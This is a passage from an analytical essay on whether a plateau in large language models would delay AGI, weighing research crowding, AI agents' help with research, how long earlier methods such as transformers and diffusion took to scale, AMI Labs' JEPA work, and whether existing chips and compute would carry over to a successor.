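Chollet thinks the number of researchers matters less than how many directions they explore. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, he said OpenAI had set back AGI by five to ten years, because it had led the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research and because the excitement about language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He said that in 2015 or 2016 a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, yet progress was faster because they tried more things. The thousandfold figure is probably loose, since the field would have had to more than double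 every year. Mike Knoop, who announced the ARC Prize with him, added that open sharing had produced the transformer.

Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) suggests that the boom might slow breakthroughs compared with the previous decade, when companies gave brilliant academics huge resources and let them publish immediately. According to NYU Courant's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026), LeCun told The New York Times that the industry's heavy emphasis on language models risks stalling progress toward genuinely intelligent systems.

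Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, tried to measure the crowding. They extracted the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract of 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025, then used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally attention was spread across them. The coefficient is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for nearly everything. It stayed flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after the transformer appeared. Citations also became more concentrated.

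Lu and colleagues then treated each noun as an idea. An idea counted as established once it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without that status. Each breakthrough brought a burst of new ideas and raised the number the field could sustain. The number of active ideas later fell below that ceiling. The shortfall was modest after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that began the deep learning boom, and severe after the transformer. Lu and colleagues conclude that a dominant method uses up the variety of ideas that researchers would have used to build its successor. They say the period since 2022 is too short for a firm claim about language models.

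This is the best evidence for crowding out, but it doesn't establish a delay of five to ten years. A noun can disappear because researchers renamed an idea or absorbed it into another. Of the researchers who changed subfield, 54% moved into AI, which is no higher than AI's share of computer-science papers by 2025 (more than 55%). The data also count LeCun's kind of research as AI, so a move into AI may add someone to the search for a successor. The study counts three major breakthroughs in 14 years, with no sign yet that the gaps between them are getting longer, although the sharp narrowing of research began only in 2017.

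The number of researchers working on alternatives can also rise while their share of the field falls. If a field grows tenfold and that share drops from 50% to 10%, their number doubles. They may still lose out on computing power, students and attention, which is closer to Chollet's complaint.

The history of reasoning models counts partly against Chollet's argument. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls in *An Alien Mind* that the company's RLSlow project produced the first convincing results for these models in mid-2023. So when Chollet complained that everybody was doing variations of the same thing, the company he blamed had been working for about a year on the method that would soon change his mind. In December 2024, he called o3 a "surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had found something new despite its concentration and secrecy.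 But outsiders couldn't build on the method until late 2024, which supports his complaint about secrecy. The method is also an extension of language models, so it provides little evidence about whether the boom has delayed methods that would replace them.

### Where a plateau would send people

The argument that language models crowd out the search for a successor could weaken a sceptic's case. If it is right, the discovery rate is low partly because language models still look promising. A visible plateau would make them look less promising, and researchers would then find a successor sooner than today's discovery rate suggests.

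How much shorter depends on what researchers do next. The table shows a hypothetical case in which 5% of AI researchers work on possible successors for eight years, with a 2% chance a year of finding one. λ is set to ½ to allow for duplicated work.

| After the plateau | People working on successors | Annual discovery rate | Chance within 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fifths of researchers leave AI, and the rest divide their work as before | One fifth as many | 0.9% | 7% |
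| Nothing changes | The same | 2% | 15% |
| Half leave AI, and half of those who stay switch to successors | 5 times as many | 4.5% | 31% |
| Nobody leaves, and half switch to successors | 10 times as many | 6.3% | 41% |

A plateau could double the chance of finding a successor to large language models even if half the researchers left AI, provided that enough of the others switched to looking for one. It would reduce the chance only if researchers left in very large numbers or the remaining ones refused to switch.

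Some prominent researchers have already moved. LeCun left Meta to start his company, and Chollet left Google to found an AI start-up, according to a forum introduction to his talk, *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*. They are among a small number moving against the main trend, and both had doubted language models for years. Lu and colleagues found that mid-career, fairly well-established people were the most likely to move into AI. If such people follow success, they will readily leave language models once another method works, but they may not help much in finding it.

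Academic publishing could slow the change too. Several conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more of them. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of them very prolific, who favoured papers resembling their own work. The prolific five came to do most of the reviewing, and the accepted papers clustered around their tastes. The researchers chose the settings by hand and offer the result only as an illustration. If real conferences behave similarly, reviewing after a plateau would favour papers on language models, because many of the most prolific reviewers would specialise in them.

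All of this assumes people notice the plateau. If scores and revenue kept rising while models still couldn't acquire one essential ability, as in Byrnes's version, the outcome in the second row of the table would be the most likely.

### What the models already do

A language model that never becomes AGI could still help researchers find a successor that does. It could do engineering work, such as writing code, running experiments and fixing broken machines, so that researchers could test their ideas sooner. It could also propose an idea they hadn't thought of, or recognise which of their ideas deserves years of work.

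Most evidence about engineering comes from the companies that sell the models. Fortune (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August, and that several teams stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents now handle much of that work. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* says the company's research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

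OpenAI also said on 6 September that it had reached its goal of a "research intern", which it defines as a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It says people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that overall progress probably won't keep up with its figures for agents.

Anthropic's engineers each added roughly eight times as many lines of code a day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to a company count cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The increase is large enough to suggest a real change, but it doesn't mean discoveries also rose eightfold.

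Faster engineering also runs into whatever remains slow. At Anthropic, people now struggle to review all the code that Claude writes, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* explains. The company compares this to Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction *p* of a project *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

times faster. If engineering is 60% of a project and AI does it ten times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of about 2.2. Even instantaneous engineering would raise this only to 2.5.

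### An independent test

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested both kinds of help without relying on a company's account. They gave an agent the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. Those researchers later graded the agent's answers.

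The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credit for the chips its experiments needed. It did all the engineering, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and it produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had predicted how the agent would fail wrongly expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix.

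Graders gave one of the papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agent's initial hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but it tested them on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them after weak results. In one project it planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised its drafts, it added caveats instead of changing its approach. It spent less than half of its model budget on each project. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

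Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The comparison also isn't entirely fair, because the original authors worked for months and the agents had six days. But the agents stopped exploring long before they ran out of resources, so a shortage doesn't explain why they failed.

Existing models' tendency to drop their most ambitious hypothesis after one small experiment would be a serious weakness in a search for a successor, because someone has to keep working on a promising method while it still does worse than language models. An agent with this tendency would probably have given up on neural networks too.

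Brookings's July 2025 claim that agents were nowhere near a technician's level in AI research was too strong even at the time. Kirgis and colleagues note that one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop that year. Caution was still reasonable, because an influential 2025 study found that AI tools made experienced programmers less productive.

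The claim no longer holds as of 2026. If a technician is someone who carries out experiments and keeps the equipment running, agents did that job in both projects with hardly any help. Brookings's claim would be easier to defend today if it had compared agents with a researcher who decides what to investigate. Even as technicians, agents weaken its case for "plenty of time", because good technicians can help human researchers find a successor sooner.

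### Evidence of help with new ideas

Evidence that models help with the ideas themselves is thinner. A study by Si and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that researchers rated AI-generated proposals highly compared with human ones. But the researchers were rating only proposals, and a proposal can sound original and then fail. The most impressive-sounding company figure comes from Anthropic, which compared its models with its researchers at making decisions in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the 2025 models. Choosing well between next steps is part of research judgement, but inventing a new paradigm takes much more.

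Models can also produce ideas in bulk for researchers to test by experiment. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) reports about one success for every ten ideas when a system was asked to improve on an existing paper. It cites another project in which about 5,000 ideas led to 21 innovations, or one in 238. At that rate, a laboratory would have to test about 165 ideas for an even chance of one success. This is affordable if each test takes an hour on one chip, but very expensive if each needs a large training run, as ideas for a successor to language models might.

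Automatic search works best when a program can score every attempt. AI agents have already beaten people at tasks of this kind, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. Researchers could search for a successor the same way if they had a reliable score for the ability that current models lack. Such a score is hard to design for the ability to learn a job over several months, and each attempt would take months to evaluate.

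Models may also draw researchers towards the same ideas. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers, while AI adoption shrinks the range of topics that scientists study by 4.63%. Models learn from existing papers, so they may be most helpful to people extending the dominant method. If so, they would add to the crowding that Chollet describes.

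### Why the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining

Even modest help could grow if better models led to better research, which led to still better models. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would keep accelerating without any increase in staff or computing power. Their condition is

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1.

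They estimate the first number at 1 and the last at 6.5, measuring capability with Epoch's index. So the middle number has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, they take the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. If none of that gain existed at the start of the period, each point added

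4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%.

The fourfold figure is self-reported, and they think it is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4%. Either way, the loop falls short of self-sustaining acceleration, although they think it has been getting stronger and don't rule out reaching that point soon.

They also warn that agents could become excellent at raising benchmark scores while remaining less useful for "major breakthroughs that enable models to learn efficiently in new environments". Continual learning, one of the abilities sceptics say language models lack, would need such a breakthrough. Progress could therefore be rapid in everything a program can check, even during a plateau. They add that a narrow system might still find the missing method by chance, for example an algorithm that lets a model keep updating its parameters while in use.

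Some forecasts assume much more help than this. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that if AI researchers were as capable as human ones, companies could multiply their number about twentyfold in hours or weeks, far faster than they could train people. Such AI researchers wouldn't exist during a plateau, so they couldn't help end it.

A successor, however, requires only a discovery, not a self-sustaining loop, and agents that work as technicians could hasten that discovery without having ideas of their own. Suppose the discovery rate is 1% a year, the top of Davidson's range for the first-year chance of AGI, and agents let people test ideas twice as fast. If slow testing was holding the search back, the rate becomes 2%, and the chance of a successor within eight years rises from 8% to 15%. With a two-year lag, that increase is enough to prevent a plateau, even one that is certain to happen, from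 cutting a 50% ten-year risk by three quarters. If the field is short of ideas worth testing, the rate stays closer to 1%.

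## How long new methods have taken to reach large scale

Once someone finds a successor, developers still have to scale it up. The calculations above assumed this takes either two years or five, and the history of earlier methods gives some idea of which is closer. Three dates matter for each method: when researchers first got it working, when its results convinced the field, and when many people began using it.

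### Four methods and their dates

*Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer in June 2017 as a system for translation. The larger version took 3.5 days to train on eight graphics chips and translated English into German better than any earlier system. Three years later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) described OpenAI's GPT-3, a much larger transformer that could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input. ChatGPT followed in November 2022.

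Convolutional networks recognise images by passing the same small filters over every part of a picture. LeCun built his in the late 1980s, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. Most of the field remained unconvinced until 2012, when Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. The next year, Google was using a similar network to search people's photos.

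Diffusion models learn to remove noise from pictures, which lets them generate a new picture from pure noise. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced them in 2015. Ho, Jain and Abbeel got them to produce convincing images in 2020, and DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion brought them to the public in 2022.

Pachocki dates OpenAI's first convincing results with reasoning models to mid-2023, but the public first saw the method in September 2024, with o1. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

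| Method | First version | Convincing demonstration | Large-scale use | Wait before demonstration | Wait after it | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | May 2020, GPT-3 | November 2022, ChatGPT | 2 years 11 months | 2 years 6 months | *Attention Is All You Need*; *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*; Astral Codex Ten |
| Image networks | Late 1980s | 2012, AlexNet | 2013, photo search | About 23 years | Under 1 year | The Next Web; Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton; Google |
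| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2020 | 2022, image generators | About 5 years | About 2 years | Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues; Ho, Jain and Abbeel; the developers' releases |
| Reasoning models | Mid-2023, inside OpenAI | September 2024, o1 | January 2025, first major rival | Over 1 year | 4 months | Pachocki; OpenAI's and DeepSeek's releases |

The wait after a convincing demonstration was at most two and a half years, while the wait before it ranged from about one year to 23. Two years is therefore a fair guess for the lag only if we start counting when the field is convinced, and that moment is much easier to identify afterwards. The transformer convinced translation researchers in 2017, but it was hard to foresee ChatGPT from a better translation program.

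A sceptic could object that mass use isn't the same as a dangerous scale. Developers have been scaling up transformers for nine years, and if step 1 is right, they haven't built AGI and never will this way. If a successor also needed nine years of scaling, a ten-year period would leave one year to find it, and even Alexander's rule with *A* = 9 gives only a 10% chance of that. His argument depends on a successor skipping most of the years that transformers have taken.

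### Did scaling up take most of the five years?

Alexander thinks it could because, as he argued at Astral Codex Ten, most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up. We can check this by estimating the computation that went into each model. The original transformer trained on eight chips, each performing about 9.5 × 10^12 operations a second, so it used

3.5 × 86,400 × 8 × (9.5 × 10^12) ≈ 2.3 × 10^19 operations.

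For larger models, OpenAI counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, then triples the total to include the work of adjusting the parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 operations.

Between June 2017 and May 2020, the computation used to train the leading transformer grew about 14,000-fold, doubling roughly every two and a half months, so those 35 months were probably spent mainly on scaling up.

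The next 30 months are harder to describe as scaling up. In early 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model it had trained on human ratings to answers from GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size. Much of ChatGPT's popularity came from that training and from putting the model in a chat window. Scaling up took at most 35 of the 65 months, or 54%. Alexander's "most" is just about right, but more chips wouldn't have removed the other two and a half years.

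His claim about scaling is better supported. Companies that can perform 10^26 operations in three months could repeat GPT-3's training in about seven hours, and a successor to large language models could start at that scale if it ran well on the same chips.

Diffusion models are a better test of what happens when enough hardware already exists. Stable Diffusion's developers reported using 150,000 chip-hours. Even at the chips' full theoretical speed, that is about half of GPT-3's computation, so companies already had enough hardware for it in 2020. The popular image generators still came two years after Ho, Jain and Abbeel's results. In that time, researchers worked out how to control the images with text, compressed images to reduce the computation needed for training, and collected billions of captioned examples.

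Reasoning models spread much faster because developers could build them from language models that were already trained, which is also why people dispute whether they are a new method. These cases suggest that a successor would take some months to reach large scale if developers can add it to a language model, and about two years if they must train it from scratch.

The length of the lag doesn't change the risk much over ten years. With a two-year lag, a plateau cuts the risk by at least three quarters if the discovery rate is no higher than 1.7% a year. With a one-year lag, that limit falls to 1.5%. The lag matters more over five years. Shortening it from two years to four months raises the chance under Alexander's rule with *A* = 9 from 25% to 34%.

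### What would still take time

A laboratory with plenty of chips would still have to make the new method train reliably, gather data for it and perhaps find a use for it. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), at Meta and research institutions in Montreal, illustrate the first two tasks in *RoboJEPA*. They trained robot world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters. They say the largest is the biggest JEPA predictor so far.

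In simulation, only models trained with more than 10^22 operations could solve the tasks that involved interacting with objects. That threshold is about one ten-thousandth of the computation used to train the largest language models, so a shortage of chips is unlikely to have kept these models small.

The models improved predictably with size when they used an encoder called V-JEPA 2.1, but not with its predecessor, V-JEPA 2. The researchers also found that one adjustment inside the network was particularly important for keeping training stable as the models and datasets grew. A method can therefore seem unable to scale until someone changes one component, and it's hard to predict how long finding that component will take.

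With those choices made, the error in the model's predictions followed

error = *mC*^(α − γ ln *C*) + *e*₀,

where *C* is the computation spent on training, *e*₀ is the error that no amount of computation would remove, and the other letters are constants. If γ is zero, this is an ordinary power law like the one for language models. Otherwise, the benefit of each tenfold increase in computation changes as the models grow.

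A law like this shortens the lag because developers can estimate what a larger model will achieve before they pay for it. Researchers published an influential one for language models in January 2020, 34 months before ChatGPT. The same interval from October 2026 would end in August 2029. That date gives a rough sense of the time involved, but it isn't a forecast, since robots that grasp and move objects are a long way from a general assistant.

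Collecting data may be the slowest part. Zholus and colleagues combined 23 public datasets and got 15,022 hours of video, slightly less than the 16,000 hours a four-year-old has been awake in LeCun's comparison. Only 6,692 of those hours came with a record of what the robot did. Real robots can't produce data faster than real time. If a company ran 1,000 of them for 2,000 hours a year each, it would need more than three years to collect a thousand times as much action data. With 10,000 robots it would need about four months, so money can shorten the wait, but people would still have to build and supervise the robots.

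A method that learns mainly by watching would avoid much of this because so much video already exists. Odyssey, a Californian company, trained its Odyssey-3 model on internet video, recordings of games and physics simulators. According to Inc. Russia, the company claims a few dozen hours of demonstrations were then enough to teach a system built on the model to control robot arms. A controller trained on about two hours of one video game also worked in another game without further training.

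If those claims are correct, a successor could learn most of what it needs from video and only a little from acting. The claims need independent testing. Odyssey's best score on a physics test came from generating eight videos for each task and selecting one, and the version it has released needs more work before it can run robots.

If a system had to learn a job over several months, developers could use more chips to run many attempts at once, but each attempt would still take as long. Simulators can help where they are accurate enough. Zholus and colleagues found that a model's prediction error on recorded data was strongly correlated with its success at planning, so developers may also need fewer trials on real robots.

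Part of the transformer's five years went to finding uses, but that step may be irrelevant to catastrophe, because a laboratory could run a dangerous system internally without a product to sell. Uses matter mainly if the laboratory needs revenue to pay for the next, larger model. World models may be slow to earn that revenue. CNA's *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03 billion* reports that AMI's first target customers include carmakers, aerospace companies and drug companies. A factory has to test a new control system much more carefully than most people test a chatbot.

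Once one group has developed a method, others can often copy it. Zholus and colleagues released their models and code. A university in Abu Dhabi did the same with PAN 2, a world model that predicts events as video, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). If a successor to large language models were released this way, competing developers could skip much of the lag in reaching large scale.

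### Methods that waited for decades

Backpropagation calculates how much each of a network's parameters contributed to an error, so that training can adjust them. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying method in 1970, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised its use in neural networks in 1986. In 2012, AlexNet convinced most of the field that large networks trained this way could beat the alternatives at recognising images. This was 42 years after Linnainmaa's publication and 26 years after the 1986 paper.

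The basic idea hardly changed in that time, but researchers lacked the conditions it needed, including ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled training pictures, fast graphics cards and better ways of training deep networks. Training AlexNet took only two gaming cards and less than a week. Someone in 1990 could not have predicted when backpropagation would matter from the date it was invented.

Sceptics can argue from this that JEPA might also have to wait decades. Their critics can reply that a successor may already be published but missing one ingredient, and that image networks went from a contest to a Google product in under a year once the ingredients were in place. I don't think the date of invention supports either side. Knowing why a method had to wait is more useful, because chips and text are now abundant but records of robots acting are not.

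The table also includes only methods that succeeded. In 2017, the same year as the transformer, Hinton and two colleagues published capsule networks, which they hoped would fix weaknesses in convolutional networks, but capsule networks have never replaced them. If the table included every promising method that has not yet reached large scale, the typical time would be much longer.

Long waits like these are evidence against a quick successor. The discovery rate counts only *workable* successors, so large image networks count as discovered in 2012, and capsule networks still don't count. A sceptic can use the decades before 2012 to argue for either a low discovery rate or a long lag, but using them for both would count the same delay twice.

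### AMI Labs as a live case

JEPA is partway through this process. LeCun proposed the design in 2022, and by 2025 Meta's V-JEPA 2 could plan simple robot actions. By October 2026, JEPA was a little over four years old, and the largest JEPA predictor had 8 billion parameters. When the transformer was that age, GPT-3, which has 22 times as many parameters, had been out for more than a year.

This is some evidence against Alexander's view, since JEPA's developers had far better hardware available. But he was describing a laboratory "willing to bet" on a new method, and Meta had other priorities. According to The Next Web, LeCun says Meta spent 2025 trying to catch up with its rivals' language models.

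AMI Labs is a clearer test of what happens when someone does bet on a new method. *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (Smith, 2025) reports that LeCun founded the company to continue research he had been doing at Meta and New York University. The company announced its $1.03 billion in funding on 10 March 2026 (AMI Labs, *Official launch*, 2026).

In *H-JEPA* (2026), its researchers describe a working version of the layered design that LeCun wants for long-range planning. The upper levels set subgoals for the lower ones. With three levels, success at navigating a simulated maze rose from 18% to 73%, according to The French Tech Journal's *The AMI Labs Observatory*. That is encouraging for LeCun, but a maze is an early demonstration by any standard. (The French Tech Journal also presents RoboJEPA as AMI's work, although none of its researchers lists AMI as an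 employer.)

AMI's leaders have given different impressions of when a product might appear. *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* (Becher, 2026) reported in February that AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, expected the first usable results to take "about one year". LeCun has hoped for industrial uses in 2027, but has also indicated that a product may be about five years away. Michael Rabbat, another co-founder, said the company was still doing research and had no plans to announce products or a timetable, according to Cadena 3's *Las empresas de modelos mundiales mantienen secretos sobre sus innovaciones tecnológicas*.

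Begeek's *World models* (2026) suggests that the silence is strategic, because a company that names its market too early invites others to get there first. The silence therefore isn't strong evidence of slow progress. OpenAI had convincing results from reasoning models for over a year before the public saw one. The first major rival to o1 came only four months after its release, so outsiders' warning was much shorter than the actual lag between OpenAI's early results and that rival.

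FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* gives May 2028 as the median date for AMI's first public product, model or programming interface, with an 80% interval from March 2027 to January 2031. The forecast also gives a 15% chance that a world model will beat the best language models on a recognised benchmark before 2028.

These numbers are the judgement of one forecaster, who listed the main facts about AMI up to August 2026 and weighed them without describing a formal model. LeCun's old laboratory at Meta often released models with its papers, which suggests an early date. But a later date is suggested by the fact that AMI had so far published theory without models, and its first applications were for selected partners. The forecaster admits to believing in language models, and says this may have affected an earlier, low ranking of AMI.

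The 15% is the chance that AMI itself releases a system, compares it with leading language models and beats them on a test that is well known or independently verified, which is different from the chance that JEPA works. The release forecast implies about a 39% chance of a release by the end of 2027, if its 80% interval leaves 10% on each side and the chance rises steadily from 10% in March 2027 to 50% in May 2028. The 15% then implies that a released system would have a 38% chance of meeting the other conditions.

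That looks generous, because LeBrun calls world models complementary to language models and may not want such a contest. FutureSearch does expect any win to come in areas where language models are weak, such as planning from video.

AMI's first release would be closer to a demonstration than to large-scale use. If it convinced the field in May 2028, as GPT-3 did in 2020, and large-scale use took another 30 months, that use would come in November 2030. If the release came in January 2031 instead, large-scale use would come in July 2033. Both dates are within the near term, so AMI's lack of a product is little reassurance to anyone who expects its method to lead to AGI.

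## Whether chips, data centres and money would carry over

Those dates assume that AMI could get enough chips and money to scale up its method. Companies have bought a huge number of chips for language models, and a successor that ran well on them could reach large scale quickly if someone still wanted to pay for it. The data centres would remain after a plateau, but the plateau could scare off the investors who would fund the search for a successor.

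### What AI chips do quickly

Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication. A layer with *n* inputs and *m* outputs stores its parameters in a matrix, *W*, with *m* rows and *n* columns. It multiplies its inputs *x* by *W* to get *Wx*, which takes *mn* multiplications and about as many additions. If a chip handles *B* examples at once, it puts their inputs side by side in a second matrix and multiplies *W* by that. The individual multiplications don't depend on each other's results, so thousands of small circuits can do them at the same time.

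Handling many examples at once matters because a chip takes much longer to fetch a parameter from memory than to use it. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes quotes figures from Jacob Cannell, who also writes about AI and the brain. Graphics chips of about 2022 could do up to 10^15 operations a second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes a second. If a parameter takes up two bytes and each example uses it for one multiplication and one addition, the chip does one operation per example for every byte it fetches. It therefore needs to handle about 1,000 examples at a time to reach its top speed, and runs at about a thousandth of that speed with only one.

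Language models suit these chips well. In training, the chip works on all the tokens of a text at once, and when people use the model, companies run many users' requests through the same parameters together. JEPA should suit the chips about as well. Its encoder and predictor are ordinary deep networks, and Meta's V-JEPA models use transformers, as language models do. Planning is partly sequential, because each step of a plan depends on the one before, but a chip can try thousands of plans at once.

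Symbolic methods are a worse fit for AI chips. A program that follows rules through a large store of knowledge jumps around in memory, because each lookup depends on the result of the last. Goertzel's design would do a lot of this. Ordinary processors handle such work better, and data centres have those too, though fewer of them.

Continual learning could also make chips less efficient at serving many users. If every user's copy of a system kept adjusting its own parameters, a chip could no longer fetch a parameter once and use it for a thousand people. Developers could reduce this problem by letting only a small part of the network change.

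### Ideas that waited for the right machine

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea often wins because it suits the hardware and software of its day, even if other ideas are better. This held neural networks back for decades, because ordinary processors were bad at multiplying large grids of numbers. In the 1980s engineers built special machines for AI, but they designed most of them for the languages of rule-based programs, and these were little use for neural networks. The company behind one of the machines, the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after it lost its American military funding.

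Hardware from one field can carry over to another extremely well or hardly at all. Engineers designed graphics chips for video games and animation, but the chips turned out to work very well for neural networks. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

Hooker worried that more specialised chips would make unusual ideas more expensive to try. Her main example is capsule networks, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips designed for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about diffusion models that generate text, but this example is less convincing because those models generally use transformers too.

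Nvidia's and Google's chips, which do most AI work, are programmable, so they would run a successor to large language models, though an unusual method might run slowly. The worst hardware for a successor would be a chip that ran only transformers. The start-up Etched announced one, called Sohu, in June 2024 and said that it couldn't run most other kinds of network. If data centres were full of such chips, a successor without transformers would have to wait for new ones.

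Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. Advanced designs cost more now, but the largest technology companies could easily afford even several times that amount. The delay is a bigger problem. Chip makers want a use that will last at least three years, so they probably wouldn't start until the successor had shown promise, which could extend the lag from two years to four or five. Hardware made from new materials would take 10 to 20 years.

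A sceptic could therefore defend step 3 by arguing that AGI needs a machine nobody makes yet. LeCun can't easily use this argument, since JEPA runs on today's chips. Marcus can't either, unless the symbolic part of his hybrid is much more demanding than the neural part.

### How much computation a successor might need

If a successor to large language models needs less computing power than companies already own, those companies could scale it up as soon as they knew how it worked. AI researchers call this surplus a compute overhang. Alexander relies on one at Astral Codex Ten when he says a laboratory could quickly supply enough computation to train "human-brain-sized models".

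Byrnes's estimate of what such a model would need starts from a report on the brain, Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, and goes roughly as follows:

1. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between its cells. If each carries a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second, the total is 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second.
2. Count one arithmetic operation for each signal. The brain then does at most 10^14 operations a second.
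3. A well-written program should need much less, because it would copy how the brain learns without simulating its cells. (A computer can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes far longer.)
4. An RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, does 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second.

Byrnes estimates a 75% chance that one good gaming computer from January 2023 could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. This assumes that people already know how to build the AGI and have spent about three years making it efficient. The first version could need far more computing power.

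Byrnes's estimate may be too low. The brain report's upper figures are 10^15 signals a second and 100 operations per signal, which gives 10^17 operations a second, a thousand times his figure. Cannell also arrives at 10^17, because most of the brain's possible connections don't exist and a graphics chip would waste time multiplying by zero for the missing ones. He thinks fetching the parameters would take about 100 gaming cards. Byrnes worries most that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with brute-force computation.

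Byrnes has also corrected his estimate of how much information an adult brain stores. In 2024 he raised the maximum from about 10 gigabytes to 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. That is more than the card's memory can hold, but Byrnes kept his 75%, saying he had already allowed for errors of this size.

An AGI would need computation for training as well as for running. Byrnes points out that raising a baby into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of that engineer's work. But Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has suggested that training an AI might take several hundred million times as much computation as running it for a year.

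We can put rough prices on these estimates with a method from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. It divides the number of operations by what a rented chip really achieves in an hour, then multiplies by the hourly rent. For a chip that can do 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, works at 25% of that speed and costs $2 an hour, the price of *C* operations is

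*C* / (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600) × $2.

| Assumption | Operations to train | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's brain, 20 years of learning | 6 × 10^22 | $140,000 |
| Cannell's brain, 20 years of learning | 6 × 10^25 | $140 million |
| Largest training runs of 2025 | 10^26 | $225 million |
| Byrnes's brain, with a training ratio of 300 million | 10^30 | $2 trillion |

Byrnes and Cannell disagree by a factor of a thousand, but this makes little difference here because on either estimate the system would take less computation than the largest language models. The training ratio matters much more, because a successor that learned as efficiently as a person would have an overhang, while one with Karnofsky's ratio would need about 10,000 times the computation of the largest training run so far. Sceptics often complain that language models need far too much data. If efficient learning is the missing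 ability, whoever finds it will probably have plenty of chips. If it is something else, such as better planning, the successor might still be too expensive to scale up.

An AI that learns the way a person does would also learn things in order, and extra chips can't always speed that up. Byrnes thinks computers could eventually run such a mind at 100 times human speed, which would cut the 20 years of learning to about ten weeks.

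The overhang keeps growing while researchers look for a new approach. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's AI chips could together fetch 70 million terabytes a second by March 2026, and this figure was growing 4.1-fold a year. By Cannell's estimate, that is enough to run about 700,000 brain-sized systems at once. If the same growth continued through a two-year delay, the number would rise about 17-fold, to nearly 12 million. The delay could therefore end with a faster and larger scale-up than would have happened without it. Byrnes says this worry is a common reason for wanting AGI sooner, but he doesn't accept the argument because he thinks there are already far too many suitable chips for anyone to control.

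### Gains that appear only at large scale

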